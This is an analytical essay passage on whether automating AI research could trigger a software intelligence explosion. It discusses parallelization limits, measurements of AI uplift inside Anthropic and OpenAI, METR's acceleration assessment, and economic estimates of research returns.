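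Trammell grants that AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and logs without years of education. Automation might therefore raise the ceiling a lot at once. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents used a makeshift message board, which is a little evidence that agents can already coordinate in fairly large groups. That is about the size of a research department, but breaking into a company is a different kind of task from research, and the incident is weak evidence of what a million agents could do.

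Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied now.

In the longer run, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than that but still outpaces the technology being improved, an explosion can still happen, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, and that automated research will still probably lead to an explosion. His argument shows that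 a ceiling exists at any given moment, but not whether it is at ten thousand researchers or ten million.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could help to find this ceiling. Larger and larger groups of agents would work on the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. If a thousand agents got hardly further than a hundred, the ceiling for that problem would be close. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily they could raise the ceiling. The fixed period and common starting point help to separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of the research.

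### What the count establishes

The count gives reasonable support to the second claim. If an expert-level automated researcher existed, a leading developer would probably have enough chips to run more copies than it has human researchers, either immediately or after about a year of falling costs. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

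The count doesn't show that such a system exists or is close. All the token figures come from tasks that AI can at least attempt today, and Epoch AI says explicitly that 7 million digital workers did not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. The count also doesn't allow for failed attempts. A system that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts per task, plus some way to recognise the successful one. For work that no copy can do, such as choosing a research direction as well as the best people do, adding copies may not help at all.

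## Measure how much AI already speeds up AI research

No AI company has replaced its researchers with AI systems yet, but at least one now has AI do most of its programming. If that had left the pace of progress unchanged, there would be good reason to doubt that full automation would speed it up much.

Published figures for how much AI speeds up AI research range from less than twofold to twelvefold, mostly because they measure different things. Some give the share of the work that AI does. Others give the uplift, or how many times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it. A few give the pace at which a company's models improve. Only the pace measures this speedup directly, and it is the hardest for outsiders to measure because most of the data is inside the companies.

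### The share of the work that AI does

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and cover only lines of production code. The true share may be a little higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from automatic tools, not people.

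The share of code lines that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up work. Suppose an engineer used to spend a fifth of the week typing code and now leaves all of that typing to Claude. AI then writes 100 percent of the code, but the engineer gets through only 1.25 times as much work.

Output per person, by contrast, makes the gain look too large. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would hardly have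 spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes did not free up four years for research.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at AL4, where it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

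According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was either at AL3, where AI does a lot but a person still directs it closely, or at AL4, where AI leads. None was at AL5. So at least 64 percent of the work was still closely directed by a person.

The ratings come from Slack messages and other work records. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for measuring this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The result must also depend on how one divides research into pieces and weights them. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent is too large to be noise, but I would not be surprised if another method gave 15 or 40 percent instead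 of 26.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is about three times the combined staff of all the leading AI companies. The agents aren't equivalent to 30,000 researchers, since people still choose and supervise what they do. Their contribution currently seems to be limited more by their abilities than by their number.

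In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. That seems reasonable, because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments. But a share that grows 100-fold must start at 1 percent or less. It might have gone from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and the growth is hard to interpret without knowing which.

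### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys come closer to measuring uplift because they ask the people who do the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers' self-reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

Estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude gains like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

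By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a gain for each person does not mean an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions.

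Even a better survey would have a more basic problem. To estimate uplift, people have to imagine doing their present work without AI, and some of them haven't worked that way for months. One Anthropic employee said they had last written code themselves about five months earlier.

The trend might be more informative than the level. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, a rise from four to twelve still means uplift tripled. But the trend is less reliable than it looks, because the March poll covered research teams in general, while the October figure is for users of one especially capable model.

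### Controlled trials

A controlled trial avoids the guesswork. The experimenters randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the two sets of tasks take.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

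The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools were much weaker than today's and few could work unattended for long. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may be more lasting. They thought they had needed 80 percent of the usual time but had needed 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimated fourfold uplift in March would be about 2.7-fold, and their estimated twelvefold uplift in October would be about eightfold. I know of no reason the factor should have stayed the same, so these corrected figures are only a guess at the size of the problem.

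Repeating the trial would be difficult today. Developers who use agents for most of their coding may refuse to take part if they have to do half of their tasks without AI. Others may take part but leave out the tasks where AI helps them most, which would make the measured gain too small.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A company could give randomly chosen researchers the newest model and the rest its predecessor, so nobody would have to work without AI. The result would also be more useful for judging the feedback loop, which depends on how much each further improvement in AI helps research. A large total uplift doesn't settle this, since most of it might have come from older models.

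### Performance on research tasks

Researchers can test what AI systems can do instead of timing people. The most familiar measure is the time horizon. Anthropic estimates that this has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven, and that models went from handling four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later.

Those figures are for a 50 percent chance of success, which is too low to be much use to someone who needs the work done. At 80 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from nearly five hours to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

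A rough calculation shows how an agent's reliability affects uplift. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that would take the engineer five hours, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 50 percent success rate, the engineer spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours, a gain of about 1.4-fold. At 90 percent, the average is 1.5 hours and the gain is about 3.3-fold. Even at 100 percent, the hour of checking limits the gain to fivefold.

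#### Problems with a score

AI systems do best on research problems where a program can score each attempt. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

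The test shows a large improvement between models on the same problem, and a clear lead over a person who works on it for a day. But the 52-fold gain depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is. It can't be compared directly with the 31-fold gain that 36 people achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun, because the two started from different code. It also doesn't measure a speed-up of real training runs, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way.

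Agents have also completed one small research project almost by themselves. Anthropic had them study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent matches the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent matches that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 percent after roughly a week. The agents scored 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

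That is an impressive result, and the agents designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A system that can test hundreds of ideas against one score tends to find ideas that suit that score.

#### Problems without one

The evidence on messier work is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in published tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for optimisation problems but solved few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues point out that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They call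 it an early proof of concept, and peer review is easier to pass at a workshop than at the main conference.

Anthropic's records of everyday use look better. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. However, another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded. Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude, so the figures can change when the mix of tasks does.

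Research also involves deciding what to try next. To test how well Claude models do this, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The judge preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. It preferred the idea from Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, 64 percent of the time, with a sampling error of about 8 points either way.

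Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Claude makes better research decisions than people. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the models had the better idea only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, the two results imply that the model has the better idea about 24 percent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). People would have to go wrong at about two decisions in three for the model to have the better idea half the time.

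A model that is wrong more often than the researcher could still provide a valuable second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to rely on it. The test doesn't measure how much such second opinions help.

### Why large gains on tasks become small gains overall

Suppose AI makes 40 percent of a company's research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, so the whole is about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

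$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Even if the 40 percent took no time, the remaining 60 days would limit the speed-up to about 1.7-fold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when Claude began writing more of the code and human review became a new bottleneck.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But they do more of whatever has become easier, such as testing ten versions of an idea instead of two. The extra work has some value, so the formula can understate the benefit a little, although the tenth version is usually worth less than the second.

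The gain shrinks twice more before it shows up in better models. Research labour is only one input to better software. If it drives half of software progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a 1.56-fold gain in labour makes software progress 1.56<sup>0.5</sup> = 1.25 times as fast.

Software is also only one source of progress, because companies keep increasing the compute they use to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency, *A*, has tripled each year while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If a given percentage increase in either one has the same effect on capability, software accounts for about 42 percent of progress. Making software progress 1.25 times as fast would then make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

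So a tenfold gain on 40 percent of the work might speed up AI progress by only about 10 percent. Employees could truthfully report that AI had transformed their jobs, while an outsider looking at model capabilities might see no change.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, outsiders could see a change, at least at one company. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

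METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

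This is the strongest evidence available because it measures the result. The scores already reflect any slowdown from human review, failed experiments or compute shortages.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

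#### What a twofold pace implies about software

If training compute has kept growing at its old rate, faster progress in software, including better data and post-training, must account for the whole acceleration. With the 42 percent share above, software progress would have to be about 3.1 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast (0.58 + 0.42 × 3.1 ≈ 1.9). The shares come from estimates for the industry, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, but software progress must have sped up considerably more than total progress.

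This makes the staff's claim of a twelvefold uplift slightly less strange. On Davidson and Houlden's assumption, twelve times as much labour would make software progress 3.5 times as fast if the uplift came entirely from faster thinking, and about 2.1 times as fast if it worked like extra people, who duplicate some of each other's work. The figure of 3.1 lies between the two. That isn't good evidence that the staff are right, since several quite different sets of assumptions would fit as well, but the gap between twelve and two isn't enough to refute them.

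#### Reasons for doubt

The most serious problem is that others cannot check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. METR's researchers also say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

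The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and automated research works best on those tasks. If agents improve whatever they can score, scores will rise faster than abilities that nobody has found a good way to test. METR acknowledges this limitation and adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

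The data that METR reads as a faster trend could also be read as a single jump. A much larger model, for example, could raise the scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models also account for most of the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, a slightly earlier model.

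METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. They are the best evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but three models in about four months is a short record, and outsiders can't test them. If the next few public models fall back towards the old trend, the jump will look like the better explanation.

The figure could also be too low. The confidence interval extends further above 1.9 than below it. The estimate is also an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the pace may have been faster by the end of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also looked at Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

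AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.5, with the best guess near METR's estimate. Applying this range to the whole industry would be a mistake, because OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and a company with weaker internal models or fewer chips to run them on would presumably gain less.

#### Company thresholds

A doubling matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous and includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks from her reading of the report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands under the policy.

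The disagreement is hard to settle while the measured ratio has an interval from 1.3 to 3. A twofold threshold would fall near the middle of that range, so the company could reasonably claim to be on either side of it. A rule like this should specify the index, the period, and who does the measuring.

None of the measurements shows that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips. METR found that most progress in AI research still comes from people who use AI as an assistant.

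### What laboratories could publish

AI companies have released a lot of useful data in 2026, but METR researchers point out that the companies could release much more. The table combines requests from Cunningham et al. and Chan et al.

| Missing data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, separately from the growth of compute |
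| Research spending on people, experiments and running AI systems | How much each input contributes to progress |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How much of the acceleration comes from hiring |
| Share of technical advances that AI systems produced | AI's contribution to results, as opposed to lines of code |
| Results of autonomous AI systems on real training problems, with costs | Whether success on test problems carries over to the job |
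| How AI systems are used and overseen in important research decisions, with reports of incidents | Whether people still control the research |

The split of spending may be the most valuable item, because it would replace a lot of guesswork with an accounting figure. If a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending should roughly equal its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort, *R*, grows when that input grows by one percent. A company that spent 10 percent of its research budget on running AI systems would be acting as if one percent more AI labour added 0.1 percent to *R*. If the share rose to 50 percent, the implied gain would be 0.5 percent. OpenAI's 100-fold figure comes close to this, but it gives only the growth of a share of compute, not the share of the research budget.

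Anthropic has published one breakdown of its compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research went to safety work. The breakdown doesn't show how much of the research compute went to agents and how much to experiments.

Experiments inside the companies would be better still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. But managers make similar judgments whenever they set a budget, so they may well be better at this than engineers are at estimating what they would get done in a day without AI.

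Competitors would learn something from some of these figures, and McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is reasonable. Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports to governments and independent auditors, who could then compare companies without everything being published. But others would have to take the auditors' conclusions on trust unless the companies let the auditors publish enough of the evidence for people to dispute those conclusions.

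## Estimate whether better AI makes up for harder research problems

Anthropic's faster pace could still level off. The fourth of the six claims is that better AI adds research effort faster than the research gets harder. Economists have a standard equation for this relationship, and several researchers have tried to estimate its terms for AI.

### The law of progress

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, it reads:

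$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} \times A^{1-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the amount by which *A* rises in a given time. The term *R*<sup>λ</sup> is the contribution of research effort, with λ below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The other term, *A*<sup>1−β</sup>, describes how past progress affects the next step. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

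$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the number of researchers never changes, *A*'s growth rate halves each time *A* doubles. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next two take 12 and 24 months. With β at 0.5, they would take 8.5 and 12 months.

Full automation changes this because *R* no longer stays fixed:

1. A company with a fixed stock of chips hands all its research to AI systems. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. (Davidson and Houlden also assume this.)
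2. Putting *A* in place of *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>, or *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>.
3. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>.
4. That factor is above 1 only if λ is greater than β, which means that *r* = λ/β is above 1.

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles *r* times. If each doubling of *A* takes twice as much work as the last, *r* is 1 and progress stays at the same speed. In the earlier examples of automated companies, *r* was about 0.63 when each doubling took three times as much work as the last, and about 1.7 when it took one and a half times as much.

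### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues combine their average λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, an average over the same three subfields of AI. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.39</sup>, or 76 percent, as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take:

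$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}$$

Now suppose λ is 1.0 and β is 1.4. Each doubling takes 2<sup>0.4</sup> (about 1.32) times as long as the one before, and the same sum comes to about 157 months.

| Doubling of *A* | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (*r* = 1.39) | λ = 1.0, β = 1.4 (*r* = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.9 months |
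| Third | 2.6 months | 7.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 13.6 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 41 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 157 months |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. One company reaches that point in under a year and a half, and its software is then improving 11 times as fast as at the start. The other takes 13 years, and its progress has slowed to about a twelfth of the original speed.

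The two companies would be hard to tell apart at first. After a year, one would have completed between three and four doublings and the other just over two. Because measurements of *A* are so uncertain, outsiders might need well over a year to know which company they were watching.

The starting speed also matters. A doubling time of 4.5 months is roughly the pace of human researchers with some help from AI, and a company that had just gained a large automated workforce would probably start faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a starting doubling time of one month as an illustration, which would shorten the two cases to about 4 and 35 months. They also calculate that with *r* at only 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. By their rough estimate, this is comparable to the recent yearly improvement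 of leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. So even if *r* is below 1 and progress keeps slowing, the first year could bring very large changes.

### Falling productivity in other industries

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It measures research productivity as the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers, and finds that this has fallen sharply in fields as different as computer chips, farming and medicine. Chip density had kept doubling about every two years, but this had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

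The chip figures imply that *r* is about 5, which is above 1. Over the roughly four decades of chip data, density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density.

Eth and Davidson report similar values for computing power per dollar, about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 and about 7 for hardware over a longer period. They warn that these may be too high, because practice and larger production volumes also made factories cheaper to run. Even so, falling productivity per researcher shows that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ.

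Better chips never caused an explosion in chip progress because, for most of that time, they did not provide more researchers, so companies had to hire and pay more people. Automated AI research would remove that limit, and could cause an explosion if *r* for AI software is also above 1.

### Estimates of *r* for AI software

When *A* and *R* both grow steadily, *r* is simply the ratio of their growth rates:

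$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software. For image recognition, the median was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They give most weight to image recognition, since several of the other programs have little in common with modern AI.

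They then adjust the estimates upwards because these leave out post-training, which they think could double *r*, and new capabilities, which could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4. The adjustment for post-training relies on an informal estimate by Anthropic that it contributes about as much progress each year as better training algorithms do. Doubling *r* for post-training is probably too generous, because *r* depends on how fast effort grows as well as on how fast software improves. Companies have expanded post-training quickly, so an estimate that includes its gains should also include that growth in effort.

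The most direct estimates for language models come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which measures research effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extend below the threshold.

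Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's own staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Compute took up roughly two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. In continuous growth rates, with efficiency growing at 1.1, the calculation is:

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

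Cunningham and colleagues use the same method and get about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The estimate is therefore well above the threshold if we count papers, but almost exactly at it if we count what companies actually use.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Much of the uncertainty about *r* comes from the growth rate of *A*, because published estimates of it differ widely. The table converts these estimates into doubling times. The last column gives the *r* each estimate implies if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

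| What the estimate covers | Growth of *A* per year | Doubling time | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, from models of 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.0 |
| All of training | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 1.1 |
| All of training, more recent estimate | 10-fold | 4 months | 2.1 |

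The low figures for small and large models come from Gundlach and colleagues, who tested individual innovations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to their work, gives a similar figure of 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars on the pretraining estimates Ho collected there range from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold a year.

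These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate that holds the data fixed excludes any gain from better data, and Ho thinks better data may account for most software progress. To check his own estimate of tenfold a year, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At that rate, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient. The design changes between the two seem far too small to explain such a gain, so much of it would have to come from better data and from innovations that help only at large scale.

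Some of the agreement between published figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates: a halving of the compute needed for training every eight months; a fourfold yearly gain, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a threefold yearly gain that researchers calculated from the prices of open models. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and the price of using a model reflects the cost of running it more than the cost of training it.

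MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. These figures are estimates of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A company that is catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which may save a great deal of compute. The company with the best model has no stronger model to copy, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast automated research could improve the best models.

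The rate of progress and the measure of research effort should also cover the same work. If the tenfold figure includes gains from better data, research effort should include the people who produced that data. Counting only AI researchers would make *r* too high.

### Where the estimates could go wrong

#### Growth in computing power

All these estimates come from years in which companies added chips quickly. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and some software gains depend on scale. If a calculation credits researchers with progress that came from extra chips, it will overstate *r* for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

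Ho and Whitfill suggest a simple correction. If compute supplies two thirds of research effort and labour one third, doubling labour alone multiplies *R* by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or 1.26. The effective value of *r* is then a third of the original estimate, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. For progress to accelerate, the original estimate would have to be above 3, and only the very top of the interval for language models is that high. Even if compute supplied just half of research effort, the corrected central estimates would run from 0.6 to 0.95.

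This correction weakens the case for acceleration the most, but it may be too large. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. How much that helps depends on whether small experiments remain useful as the main models grow.

#### Papers as a measure of effort

Counts of papers and authors miss a lot of relevant work. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers. The idea owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies. If so, measures based only on the companies overstate the growth in total effort and underestimate *r*.

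The error from counting papers could also go the other way. Many people who train models at AI companies publish little, and the companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year. If the number of papers grew more slowly than the real workforce, the estimate of *r* would be too high.

#### A value of λ above 1

Duplicated effort would make λ less than 1, not 1.40. The historical data can hardly determine λ, because when *A* and *R* grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.60 and a β of 0.43 would fit such data about as well as a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

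The choice changes the forecast a lot, even though both pairs of values put *r* at about 1.4 and so imply that progress accelerates. With the lower pair, each doubling is only 11 percent shorter than the last. Nine doublings take about 26 months instead of 17, and progress ends up about 3 times as fast as at the start instead of 11 times. An *r* above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily dramatically.

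#### What *A* should measure

In the calculation, *A* must determine how many automated researchers a company can run. That number depends on the cost of running a model, but nearly all estimates of *r* use the cost of training one.

Training costs and running costs can fall at different speeds. Eth and Davidson give the example of an innovation that lets a smaller model perform equally well. A model half the size costs half as much to run, but a quarter as much to train, because it also needs only half as much training data. If all progress were of this kind, two doublings of training efficiency would give only one doubling of the workforce, so an *r* of 1.9 measured on training would count as only 0.95 in the feedback loop.

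In practice, progress makes models more efficient both to run and to train. In image recognition, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 15 months for running a model and every 16 months for training it.

More efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips. Better researchers may achieve much more than a larger number of researchers of the same quality, since no number of copies of GPT-2 could do AI research. Chan and colleagues note that the true *r* could therefore be higher than the estimates. They assume that effective researchers increase in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction.

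### Testing the loop as it is now

One can estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research effort today, instead of counting imaginary researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling *A* raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more training compute. If *r* is 1, research effort must double each time *A* doubles for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must add about 15 percent to research effort.

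They compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09). This is well below 15 percent, and even 9 percent is probably too high an estimate, because the staff may have exaggerated and labour is only one part of research effort.

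However, the result depends heavily on how fast *A* has grown. If *A* has grown tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and recent gains in capability have probably added more to research effort than earlier ones, because AI systems now do whole tasks that they could previously only help with. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration but might do so soon.

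### Thorstad's case against the singularity

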